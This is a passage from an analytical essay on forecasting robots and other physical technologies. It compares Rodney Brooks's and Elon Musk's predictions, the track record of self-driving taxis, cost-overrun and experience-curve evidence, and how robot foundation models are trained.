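| The home robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Open |
| The home robot as an affordable product | 2035 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

Brooks has not been wrong about robots so far, but his format makes that easier, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing arrives early. His prediction about the package robot will be equally correct if the robot appears in 2029, in 2090, or never, so a slippage ratio above 1 cannot count against it. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2028" beside every item on a long list of speculative inventions would also have an excellent record.

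Brooks partly acknowledges this. He says that overall he has been a little too optimistic, and that the real dates for his two early calls are much further off than 2028. He also describes his dates for the home robot as "in real danger", even though a late arrival cannot make them wrong. He seems to privately treat them as estimates of when things will happen, and by that standard several are already slipping. The only robot prediction in the table that can be wrong by being either too early or too late is the one about hands, which has to come true between 2030 and 2040.

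A smaller problem is that Brooks scores some forecasts before they are due and picks only the ones that look safe to call. He is very likely right in this case, since nobody has shown a robot that reliably helps a frail person out of bed even once a day, and a product would have to follow within 18 months. But he counts a demonstration only if it works "again and again", and he dismisses videos filmed in tidy homes as theater. If one success were enough, some of his verdicts on laboratory demonstrations would be open to dispute.

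A forecast that something won't happen before a given date is still informative when other people confidently predict that it will. In 2022 Musk suggested that a successor to Optimus might care for elderly people at home, and he hoped to reach consumers between 2025 and 2027. Brooks had said that no robot would provide that kind of physical help before 2028. The two forecasts conflict, and with a year left Brooks's looks much safer.

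In March 2025 Brooks added a prediction that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He thinks developers are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. He also predicted that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to stand near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system.

The dexterity claim is even harder to test than the older ones, because Brooks gives no criteria for "pathetic". He says that dexterity may improve markedly over the decade and still be pathetic. He had earlier predicted that dexterous hands will be generally available by 2040. If both predictions are right, those hands must arrive within a window of about four years, unless he means something less than human skill by "dexterous".

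He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses, where humanoid makers hope to find customers. A few of the failings he listed for humanoids in January 2026 were already out of date. He said they could not get up after a fall or recharge themselves, but researchers had shown Unitree's G1 standing up from the floor in early 2025, and UBTECH, another Chinese maker, had shown a robot changing its own battery that summer.

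One of his predictions is holding up so far, although he gave it no date. He expects companies to keep the word "humanoid" while changing what it means, first by replacing legs with wheels. Counterpoint's ranking of humanoid makers already includes Galbot, whose S1 has two arms and wheels. Wheeled robots could therefore satisfy a forecast about humanoids even if its author imagined them walking.

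The 2016 survey's task, folding laundry as well and as fast as a store employee, would be a fairer test of the claim about hands. If customers can buy, before the end of 2035, a robot that does this with unfamiliar clothes and no human control, Brooks will have been wrong in any ordinary sense of the word "pathetic". Musk has promised human-level dexterity for Optimus and expects to solve its remaining problems around the end of 2027, so the two men disagree by at least eight years.

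## What does the record of self-driving cars add?

Self-driving cars come closer than any other case to a completed test of the two ways of forecasting. Like a humanoid robot, a driverless car is a machine run by AI in the physical world, but driverless cars are years further along, and members of the public now pay to ride in them. Musk and Brooks disagreed about driverless cars long before they disagreed about robot hands, and many of the dates they argued over have passed.

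### From a freeway demonstration to a taxi service

Brooks remembers a 1987 talk about the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns's car, which drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He thinks people began to see such cars as practical only in 2007, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race through mock city streets. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2012 Brooks rode in one of its cars onto a highway and safely back to the office.

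Soon companies were promising the public driverless cars. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, reported that Google hoped to commercialize its technology by 2020 and that Musk expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". Musk expected regulators to take another year to approve it, and five or more in some places. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts from 2017 by industry executives. Eighteen had fallen due by January 2026, and by his reckoning none had come true.

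Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular service in the center of a major city, San Francisco. One of its cars then dragged a person whom another car had just hit, and Brooks says the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it for good in December 2024.

Google's project became Waymo, which is now the clear leader in the United States. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. In October 2026 the company said it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. It operates in 13 areas according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after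 California* (2026), or 15 according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo's share of all driving is still tiny. Between 2021 and 2024, its driverless cars covered about 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same places covered about 222 billion, or roughly 4,400 miles for every Waymo mile.

Self-driving cars have a very good safety record on city streets. Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for comparable human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The reduction was 95 percent for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo has an interest in such figures, but IIHS independently found a similar 81 percent reduction in injury crashes. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the institute's rates were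 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. On that measure, Waymo's rate was only 35 percent lower than the human one in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

### How the promises turned out

The table scores four of the companies' forecasts.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date given | Outcome by early December 2026 | Slippage ratio |
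|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Google commercializes its driverless technology | 2020 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 | About 1 |
| December 2015 | Tesla achieves complete autonomy | End of 2017 | Cars that Tesla sells still need an attentive driver | At least 5.5 |
| April 2019 | One million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | A few thousand at most | At least 4.5 |
| April 2020 | Tesla robotaxis in some markets | 2021 | Austin, June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front seat | 3.1 |

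Google's forecast is the exception, and it was also the easiest to meet. "Commercialize" could mean a taxi service in part of one city, while Musk was talking about cars that could drive almost anywhere.

Musk repeatedly pushed back his dates for self-driving cars. Hudson Labs (2026), an investment-research company, lists 151 of his predictions about Tesla from February 2019 to May 2026. In 2019 he expected full self-driving that year. In January 2020 he expected it within a couple of months, in July 2020 by the end of the year, and in January 2021 he expected Tesla's software to be more reliable than a human driver that year. Hudson Labs marks all four predictions as missed. In 2014 he had been more cautious, putting the technology five or six years away. If he meant Tesla's cars, that forecast has a ratio of at least 2, much better than his later ones. If he meant any company's car on some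 streets, Waymo achieved it roughly on time.

Tesla eventually began running some of its Austin taxis without a safety monitor in the car in January 2026, and by November it was doing so in eight areas of Texas and Florida.

### From a good demonstration to a reliable service

In 2015, Musk dismissed a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage, telling Korosec, "Demoware is easy; production software is hard." He was right about the difficulty, but he still thought Tesla would need only two years to develop a self-driving car.

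A successful demonstration is little evidence that a self-driving car is safe. In Waymo's analysis, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with 100 times that rate would have 377 per million miles, or about 0.04 in a 100-mile demonstration, so it would finish without an injury crash about 96 times out of 100.

Proving that a car is safer than a person takes far more driving. People have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. If a car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering *m* million miles without a serious crash would be

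e^(−0.21*m*)

which falls to 5 percent at about 14 million miles. Even a car with a perfect record would need that distance before anyone could be fairly confident that it beat a human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues put Waymo's driverless total at 7.14 million miles in October 2023, 14 years after the project began. Tesla's taxis had covered about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October 2026, which is too few to settle the question. Simulation and supervised test drives can build confidence sooner, but they don't replace this evidence.

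The miles also matter because the hardest situations are rare. Musk spoke of "8 billion corner cases", meaning unusual events outside normal driving. One occurred on December 20, 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm first. The cars encountered more than 7,000 dark lights that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service. The company had added the check as a precaution early on, when outages led to far fewer requests.

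Crash rates don't measure this kind of failure. When one human driver freezes at a traffic light that has lost power, the driver behind usually doesn't, but a fleet running the same software can get stuck in the same way on the same afternoon.

Freeways have been harder still, although Dickmanns's car was driving on one in 1987. Potter reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and then filed a recall report listing more than a dozen drives into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later that year. On November 5 three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them on November 11. Waymo then stopped freeway rides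 in all five areas that had them. It says the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, and its city service continues. The 82 percent figure is not evidence against the regulator's finding, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways.

Regulation explains some of the delay, but not most of it. Musk expected regulators to be the last obstacle, and California's draft rules of December 2015 would have kept cars without a steering wheel off the state's roads. But Tesla's software still needed supervision when his deadlines passed, so faster approval would not have made his forecasts come true. The November ban followed failures on the road that earlier fixes had not stopped.

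### Does a car with remote help count as driverless?

Waymo's cars carry passengers with no one in the driver's seat, but people still help them. Brooks lists three groups: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car in a confusing situation to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who go out to do things like shut a door that a passenger left open. The companies don't advertise how often remote staff step in. Brooks reports a belief that it happens every few miles, but this is weak evidence.

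In his view, this is not what the industry promised in 2018. Kusano and colleagues, by contrast, describe a service without a human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Both can be right, because remote staff give instructions but do not steer or brake in real time. IIHS classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means the automation can do all the driving under certain conditions without human supervision.

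Brooks's 2018 predictions give the earliest year he thought each thing could happen, and their score depends on how one counts remote help. For the ten cities, the table leaves out his extra condition that people would also drive the same cars at other times.

| Prediction | No earlier than | If remote help is allowed | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Slightly too pessimistic: Phoenix, 2020 | Right |
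| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo got there in 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | About eight years too pessimistic: San Francisco, 2024 | Right so far |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very likely right | Very likely right |

Brooks allowed remote help when he judged the last prediction before its deadline. He reasoned that Waymo would end 2026 in ten cities and could not quintuple that number in a year. Waymo has grown a little faster than he expected, but it would still have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027.

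Waymo's rides are repeated, paid and useful, so they count as deployment with or without remote help. The amount of remote help does matter for forecasts about cost. Much of the case for driverless taxis was that a company would save the driver's wages, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money. The company keeps most of that saving if one remote worker can look after 20 cars, but loses much of it if the worker can look after only two. A forecast about humanoid robots should therefore state in advance the maximum minutes of human help allowed per hour of robot work. Without that limit, a home robot that a remote operator steers through every difficult chore could count as a success.

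### Which approach would have done better?

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the company's cars within five years. A skeptic could have adjusted that forecast using the American fusion plans of 1976 and 1980, which had already taken at least 1.6 times as long as planned. Multiplying Brin's five years by 1.6 gives eight years, which moves the forecast to 2020, the year Waymo opened in Phoenix. The exact match is luck, since 1.6 was only a minimum for power plants that still don't exist, but 2020 was a much better forecast than 2017.

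Brin's forecast would have looked cautious to someone who judged it by recent progress in DARPA's races. No vehicle finished the first race in 2004, but five finished the second in 2005, and six completed the city course in 2007.

By 2018, forecasting from the record of slow technologies still corrected executives' promises well, at least for limited services. Multiplying the three-year wait in a 2017 promise for 2020 by 1.7 and 2.3, the ratios for the oldest fusion forecasts, gives a date between 2022 and 2024. Waymo opened in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. For a car that anyone can buy and that drives itself anywhere, even the adjusted dates were too early. But Brooks's forecast of 2032 was too pessimistic, and was further from the actual date in San Francisco than many of the promises he was correcting.

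There was also hardly any trend to extrapolate in 2018. The closest data were companies' reports to California of how often test drivers took over, which each company counted in its own way. Good data appeared only after the service existed. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* extended that growth to one million weekly rides by early 2026. Waymo reported more than 500,000 weekly rides in October 2026, when the trend implied about three million.

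Mileage growth slowed as well. Waymo's total driverless distance doubled roughly every five months between October 2023 and the end of 2024. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, and the rise to 271 million by June implies a doubling time of about ten months, which is still fast for a business that has to build cars and open depots.

Forecasting from slow fields such as fusion was better at dating the first self-driving service. Extrapolating from software trends was better at forecasting growth afterwards, but only for about two years. Neither method would have let a forecaster in 2012 predict that the cars would manage San Francisco's streets before they could be trusted around roadworks on a freeway.

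### Where the comparison with humanoids breaks down

Cars, roads, traffic laws and taxi customers existed before self-driving software did. Waymo could add its sensors and computers to Jaguars, but nobody can yet buy a robot hand as capable as a person's. Brooks notes that a driving program controls three things (steering angle, engine torque and brake pressure), while a humanoid has around 80 joints.

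A car also does its job without touching anything except the road, whereas a robot has to touch things to be useful, so it has to cope with their weight, friction and softness, which cameras measure poorly. A car in trouble can usually pull over and wait for help, as Waymo's did during the power cut. Switching off a walking robot may make it fall on someone, and at the end of 2025 humanoid makers were still working out how to meet safety standards that require a stop button.

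These differences suggest that humanoids will take longer than cars did, but others point the opposite way. A warehouse robot that drops a box usually breaks only the box, so its owner doesn't need 14 million miles of evidence before putting it to work. A factory can keep people out of the robot's way and parts in the same place, which removes many of the rare situations Waymo faced on public streets. Robot developers also have AI methods that Google lacked in 2012. Most of these advantages disappear in the home, where rooms vary and people are nearby. A robot that lifts a frail person out of bed needs to be about as reliable as a self-driving car.

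## Why do some physical technologies beat their forecasts while others slip?

Fusion and synthetic cells come to mind because they were late. A forecaster who builds a reference class from them is selecting cases by outcome, so the class will show long delays even if most physical technologies arrive on time. This selection objection to slow-domain base rates is serious because several physical technologies have improved at a pace usually associated with computing.

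### Solar panels, batteries, DNA sequencing and a rocket

One watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. In their data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57 percent a year over 13 years, compared with about 39 percent a year for transistors, the standard example of rapid progress. Over the past decade, costs fell by about 90 percent for solar panels and more than 90 percent for batteries, according to Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*.

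SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times in the eight years to the start of 2018. By January 2026 the total was 582, growth of about 38 percent a year. Brooks made several predictions about SpaceX in 2018, and they have mostly proved too optimistic. But he made none about Falcon 9, and he writes that he "certainly did not foresee this volume of launches".

A steep fall in price doesn't show that a technology beat its forecasts, since forecasters may have expected the fall. Solar allows a rough check. Farmer and Lafond expected solar prices to keep falling by about 10 percent a year from 2013. Their formula gives a middle estimate of about $0.30 a watt for 2023, with a 95 percent range from about $0.07 to $1.30. The 90 percent fall over a decade that Flyvbjerg and colleagues report would take the price from $0.82 in 2013 to $0.08, far below the middle estimate and close to the bottom of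 the range. However, they don't say which decade they mean, and part of the fall may have come before 2013.

These four cases are flawed evidence for the same reason as fusion and synthetic cells, which is that people remember them for how they turned out. These four went well. SpaceX has projects that would fit on either list. Its much larger rocket, Starship, was already in development when Brooks made his predictions, and it had not reached orbit by January 2026.

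A fairer sample would include technologies that get little attention. Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from beer and polystyrene to hard drives, choosing them mainly because the data existed. Thirteen showed no statistically reliable fall in cost. Only five got cheaper by more than 12 percent a year: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Solar panels got cheaper by about 10 percent a year, no faster than several plastics, but were unusual in doing so for decades.

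Even this sample over-represents successful technologies, because a product has a price record only if somebody makes and sells it. Fusion electricity has no price, so it could not have been included. The best remedy is to sort technologies by features a forecaster could have seen in advance, before looking at how they turned out.

### How long one try takes

Engineers learn by trying a design, finding out what goes wrong and trying again, so progress should be faster when each attempt is quick and cheap. SpaceX averaged about 67 Falcon 9 launches a year between 2018 and 2026. The V-2, the first rocket to fly above the atmosphere, went through more than a thousand test launches before the German army fired it at a target in September 1944. Fusion researchers can run many experiments on one tokamak, but a larger tokamak takes decades to fund and build.

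Robots fall somewhere between rockets and software in how quickly they can be developed. In SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, Praveen Selvaraj and Ville Kuosmanen sort the work of a robotics laboratory by speed. Training a model is fast for anyone with enough data and computing power. Collecting the data is slow because teleoperation happens in real time, and testing is slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Getting from a new version of the software to a result on real robots takes days or weeks.

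Breakdowns add to the delay. A laboratory robot has hundreds of parts, and it works only when all of them do. If it had 300 parts and each worked 99.8 percent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would work only about 55 percent of the time. When a motor fails, its replacement can take two weeks to arrive.

Selvaraj and Kuosmanen run a startup that is building a fleet of test robots for other researchers, so they have a reason to stress how painful testing is. They hope to cut the wait to hours. If they or anyone else succeeds, researchers will be able to test robot software many more times a year, and its past pace of progress will be a poor guide to its future pace.

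Quick experiments alone don't guarantee fast progress, though. An experiment on a synthetic cell takes days and uses tiny amounts of material, but the field has still taken decades.

### Many small units or one large plant

Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, describes a program he helped plan in the 1990s to build 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal. The planners used three standard designs and picked one for each site by the slope of the mountain. Builders finished 19 districts in about a year, repeated the work in the next districts, and completed the program years ahead of schedule. Flyvbjerg argues that repetition was the reason, because people are bad at getting something right the first time but improve with practice, which a one-off project doesn't allow.

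Flyvbjerg and colleagues later tested the idea on 11,011 projects of 23 types. They compared each project's final cost with its budget at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. The table shows ten of these types.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind farms | 84 | 12% | 7% |
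| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power plants | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste stores | 25 | 233% | 52% |

A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, while engineers largely design each nuclear plant for its site. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the term "modular natives" for projects designed to be assembled from standard units, which include solar farms, wind farms, pipelines and power lines. These projects overran by 12 percent on average, compared with 54 percent for all others.

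The comparison is partly circular. There is no accepted way to measure how modular a project is, so the team labeled the top four types modular after looking at the ranking. Each group is also dominated by one type of project. Pipelines make up 71 percent of the modular group, and information technology (IT) makes up more than half of the other group. Without the IT projects, the other group's average overrun drops from 54 to about 33 percent, which is still almost three times the modular figure but cuts the gap in half.

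Software improves fast as a technology, but individual software projects can be less predictable than any other kind of project. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, a related study by Flyvbjerg and others, found that IT was the only one of the 23 project types whose cost overruns have no stable average. A few IT projects go so badly wrong that one more such project can shift the average of all the earlier ones.

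Large one-off plants run late as well as over budget. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian dam, found that only nuclear plants ran significantly later than hydroelectric dams, while solar and wind farms did significantly better. Overruns on dams had not shrunk in 60 years, so builders seem to have learned little from one dam to the next.

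Researchers at Boston University found similar results in separate data. The average energy project in their study cost 40 percent more than expected and took almost two years longer, and the average nuclear plant went 102.5 percent over budget. The study covered 662 projects in 83 countries, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

These figures, like the evidence for reference class forecasting, leave out the work of invention. A solar farm's builders buy finished panels, so the 1 percent doesn't include the decades of research behind them. A humanoid robot is a small, repeated unit, so its makers should be able to produce it in quantity without the delays of a nuclear plant, but a forecaster can't infer from this when they will have a design worth repeating.

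### The experience curve

The benefit of repetition often follows a simple formula, the experience curve. It relates the cost of one unit to *n*, the number of units ever made:

cost = C0 × n^(−b)

Here C0 is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. Each time *n* doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). For a typical *b* of about 0.32, this factor is 0.8, so the 200th unit costs 80 percent as much as the 100th. In the 1930s, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell by 20 percent with each doubling of production.

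Suppose a company's 1,000th robot hand costs $5,000 to make, and the cost falls 20% each time the total number made doubles. The 2,000th hand will cost $4,000, the 4,000th $3,200 and the 8,000th $2,560. Halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings. That is about three years if the total doubles every year, but about 60 if it doubles every 20 years, as it might for a type of power plant. A young product can double its total more easily, because making another 1,000 hands takes far less work than making another million.

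Solar power shows that the formula is only an approximation. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimate that its price falls 20 percent each time production doubles, which happens about every three years. At that rate the price would fall 52 percent in a decade, but they report a fall of 90 percent. Either production doubled faster in that decade or the price fell by more than 20 percent per doubling, perhaps helped by government support for Chinese manufacturers. Nuclear power costs in the United States instead rose by a factor of two or three as companies built more plants, and for decades forecasts of those costs were too low by a factor of about three.

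It is also hard to tell whether making more units causes the fall in cost. If the number of units ever made grows at a steady rate *g*, then *n* after *t* years is proportional to e^(gt), and the experience curve becomes

cost ∝ e^(−bgt)

which is just a steady percentage fall every year. The two explanations then fit the past equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from experience curves with forecasts that simply extended the yearly trend, and the experience curves were only slightly better.

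The difference matters for humanoid robots because production is growing so fast. If making robots is what lowers their cost, the recent jump in shipments should soon make them much cheaper. If costs fall mainly because of research in other industries, such as batteries and electric motors, making more robots will lower the cost less. Either way, the curve covers only the cost of making a unit, so a robot hand could become much cheaper without becoming able to fold a shirt.

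### How many parts have to change together

In McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a simple model offers a reason why some experience curves are steeper than others. A technology in the model has many parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes others that depend on it, as a heavier motor changes the load on a robot's wrist. Improvement then goes like this:

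1. An engineer picks a part at random.
2. That part and all the parts linked to it, *d* parts in total, get new random costs.
3. The engineer keeps the change only if those *d* parts are now cheaper in total.

Early on, most technologies have a lot wrong with them, and a random change often helps. As costs fall, fewer changes help. With one independent part, halving the cost makes the next improvement half as likely. With three linked parts, it becomes one-eighth as likely, because all three have to come out well together.

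In the long run, cost follows an experience curve with *b* = 1/(γd), where *n* counts attempts to improve the design and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The cost halves each time the total number of attempts grows by a factor of 2^(γd). The table assumes that γ is 1.

| Linked parts (*d*) | Cost after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
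| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 87% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many |

The typical 80 percent therefore corresponds to about three linked parts. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate, although more parts make the slow initial period longer. A humanoid's 80 or so joints are not a problem in themselves, as long as engineers can improve one without upsetting many others.

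Most designs have some parts with few links to other parts and some with many. The part that improves most slowly eventually determines how fast the total cost falls, because the others keep getting cheaper until it accounts for most of the cost. If a single part holds everything back, progress comes in jumps separated by long waits, and a smooth past trend is little help in predicting when the next jump will come. For humanoids, that part may be the hand, as Tesla's delays suggest, because making a finger softer can easily make it wear out sooner.

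This also helps explain why DNA sequencing advanced much faster than synthetic cells. A sequencing machine reads huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, and an error in one doesn't spoil the rest. In a cell, nearly every part depends on the others, and one missing DNA letter was enough to stop Venter's synthetic genome from working.

The model assumes that engineers make changes at random, whereas real ones have theories about what will work. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with diagrams of real products, but they don't do so in the paper, and γ is hard to measure separately. The links in the model also never change, but real engineers can cut them, and that may be the most important thing they do. For example, Adamala's team kept its cell growing without a metabolism by feeding it droplets, and a robot maker that replaces legs with wheels no longer has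 to retune the robot's balance each time it changes an arm.

### Measured rates of improvement

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each one improves. They had direct performance records for only about 30. Among those, the technologies that improved fastest tended to build on patents at the center of the citation network, so the team used that pattern to predict the rest. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes related signs of rapid progress, such as newer patents and more citations per patent.

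The robotics figure comes from Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), an economist's blog post that quotes a *Wall Street Journal* column on the research.

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Methods using enzymes and other biomolecules | 5.6% | 12.7 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
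| Batteries | 13.3% | 5.6 years |
| Robotics | 18.5% | 4.1 years |
| Average of all technologies | 19% | 4.0 years |
| Fastest software | Over 100% | Under a year |

Robotics improves at almost exactly the average rate for technologies, though a few very fast fields raise that average. More than 80 percent of technologies improve by less than 25 percent a year, and most of those that improve faster than computer chips are software, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

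At 18.5 percent a year, the warehouse robot in the earlier example would need about 20 years instead of five for its five doublings, which moves the date from 2031 to around 2046. But the patent estimates can be far off for a single technology. The estimate for batteries, 13.3 percent a year, would make them about 3.5 times better in a decade, while a 90 percent fall in cost means the same money buys 10 times as much battery. The robotics estimate also predates the robot foundation models that developers now rely on.

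A more direct measurement covers the conventional robots that weld and assemble in factories. In *Measuring robot quality*, Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2022) compared two price indexes for industrial robots in Japan from 1990 to 2018, one adjusted for quality and one not, and used the difference to measure how much the robots had improved. Quality improved about three percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The method doesn't count new uses made possible by better software, the kind of progress today's developers are counting on. The result therefore suggests only that robot bodies were not improving rapidly on their own before the current boom.

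In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, Brooks says that robots that lift things might become twice as efficient but not three or four times, and that their price therefore won't fall exponentially. That doesn't follow, because an ordinary silicon solar panel can't become twice as efficient either, and its price has still collapsed as manufacturers found cheaper ways to make it. His point about hands is better. Most industrial robots still pick things up with suction cups or simple two-fingered grippers, and he sees little progress in 50 years.

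Farmer and Lafond tested how far a forecaster can trust a trend by making forecasts for past years using only earlier data. For each of the 53 technologies that were reliably getting cheaper, they took six consecutive years of costs, extended the average change forward, and compared the result with what happened. They repeated this more than 6,000 times, forecasting up to 20 years ahead.

The trends generally continued, but the errors grew quickly with the horizon. Two things cause the growth. Random shocks add up from year to year, and a small mistake in the estimated rate matters more the further one extends it. For a horizon of τ years and an estimate based on *m* yearly changes, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

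τ + τ²/m

When a trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is about five times that of a one-year forecast. Technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend had implied, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

A robot maker with three or four years of data is in a worse position to forecast than the maker of any product in Farmer and Lafond's sample. Its trend is also in performance, while Farmer and Lafond tested only cost.

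### Where robots fit

The table compares fusion plants, synthetic cells, humanoid bodies and robot software on these features. The entries on linked parts are judgments, because nobody has measured *d* for any of the four.

| Feature | Fusion plant | Synthetic cell | Humanoid body | Robot software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to try a new design | Years to decades | Days | Weeks or more | Days or weeks on real robots |
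| Units | A few huge ones | Many tiny ones | Tens of thousands a year | Copies cost almost nothing |
| Parts that have to change together | Many: fuel, magnets, walls, tritium supply | Many: nearly all the cell's functions | Few in most of the body, many in the hand | Fewer, but the software has to suit the body |
| Nearest estimate of yearly improvement | None for plants | 5.6% for biomolecule methods | 8.8% for motors, 13.3% for batteries | Over 100% for the fastest software, none for robots |

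Unlike fusion developers, makers of humanoid bodies build many units, can test them cheaply and can change the design from one batch to the next. The slippage ratio of 2.3 from the oldest fusion plans is therefore a poor correction for forecasts of humanoid costs or production volumes. Solar panels and batteries are better comparisons, though factories can add capacity only at a limited rate.

Robot hands look more like synthetic cells. Engineers can try a new finger fairly quickly, but changing it affects the sensors, motors, wiring and control software. For milestones that depend on dexterity, such as folding unfamiliar laundry, a base rate from slow-moving fields is a reasonable starting point, and the synthetic-cell record fits better than the fusion record.

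Robot software is harder to classify because a company can copy an improvement to every robot it owns overnight, as with any program, but still has to test the improvement on real robots. Until simulators or large test fleets change that, the fastest software rates in the patent study are better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

Running and dancing arrived early and laundry is late, which fits this sorting. That is weak support, because anyone sorting the features today already knows those outcomes, just as Flyvbjerg and colleagues knew the overruns when they labeled their projects. An outcome nobody knows yet would be a fairer test. If the sorting is right, the price of a humanoid robot should fall by more than half well before one can match a store employee at folding clothes.

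## Does robot ability rise with data and computing, as language models' did?

So far, robot ability has risen with data and computing. Since late 2025, several groups have trained the same robot software with increasing amounts of data or computing power. Its errors fell, and its success on real tasks rose nearly every time. But the tests cover a small range of data and mostly short tasks, and most of the success rates are well below what a paying customer would accept.

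### How a robot learns from recordings

Developers usually build a robot foundation model by taking a model that already handles images and text and attaching a second network that produces movement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a typical design. The model receives camera images, a written instruction and the current position of the robot's arms. It generates the next short stretch of movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in five passes. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts again.

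To train such a model, developers play it recordings of people doing tasks and ask it to predict each next movement. They then adjust the network to shrink the gap between the prediction and what the person did. This is imitation learning. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study by Nvidia and two universities, trained a robot with jointed, human-like hands in three stages:

1. The model learned from 20,854 hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, in which software had estimated how the wrists and fingers moved.
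2. It then learned from about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras, which taught it how human hands correspond to the robot's.
3. For each final task, it practiced on up to 100 demonstrations that a person gave by steering the robot.

Other designs divide the work differently. Google DeepMind (2025) uses one model to reason about the task and write a plan, and another to move the robot. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta (2026) built a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. The robot gets a picture of the goal, uses the model to predict the results of many possible movements, and carries out those predicted to end closest to the picture. Planning this way takes several seconds.

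### Where the recordings come from

Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written. *How to Train Your Robot* (Brian Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of good, accessible text, about a thousand times what GPT-3 used in 2020. Nobody had recorded robot movements on that scale. The startup Physical Intelligence said in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that it therefore has to make its own data.

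| Source of data | Main advantage | Main drawback |
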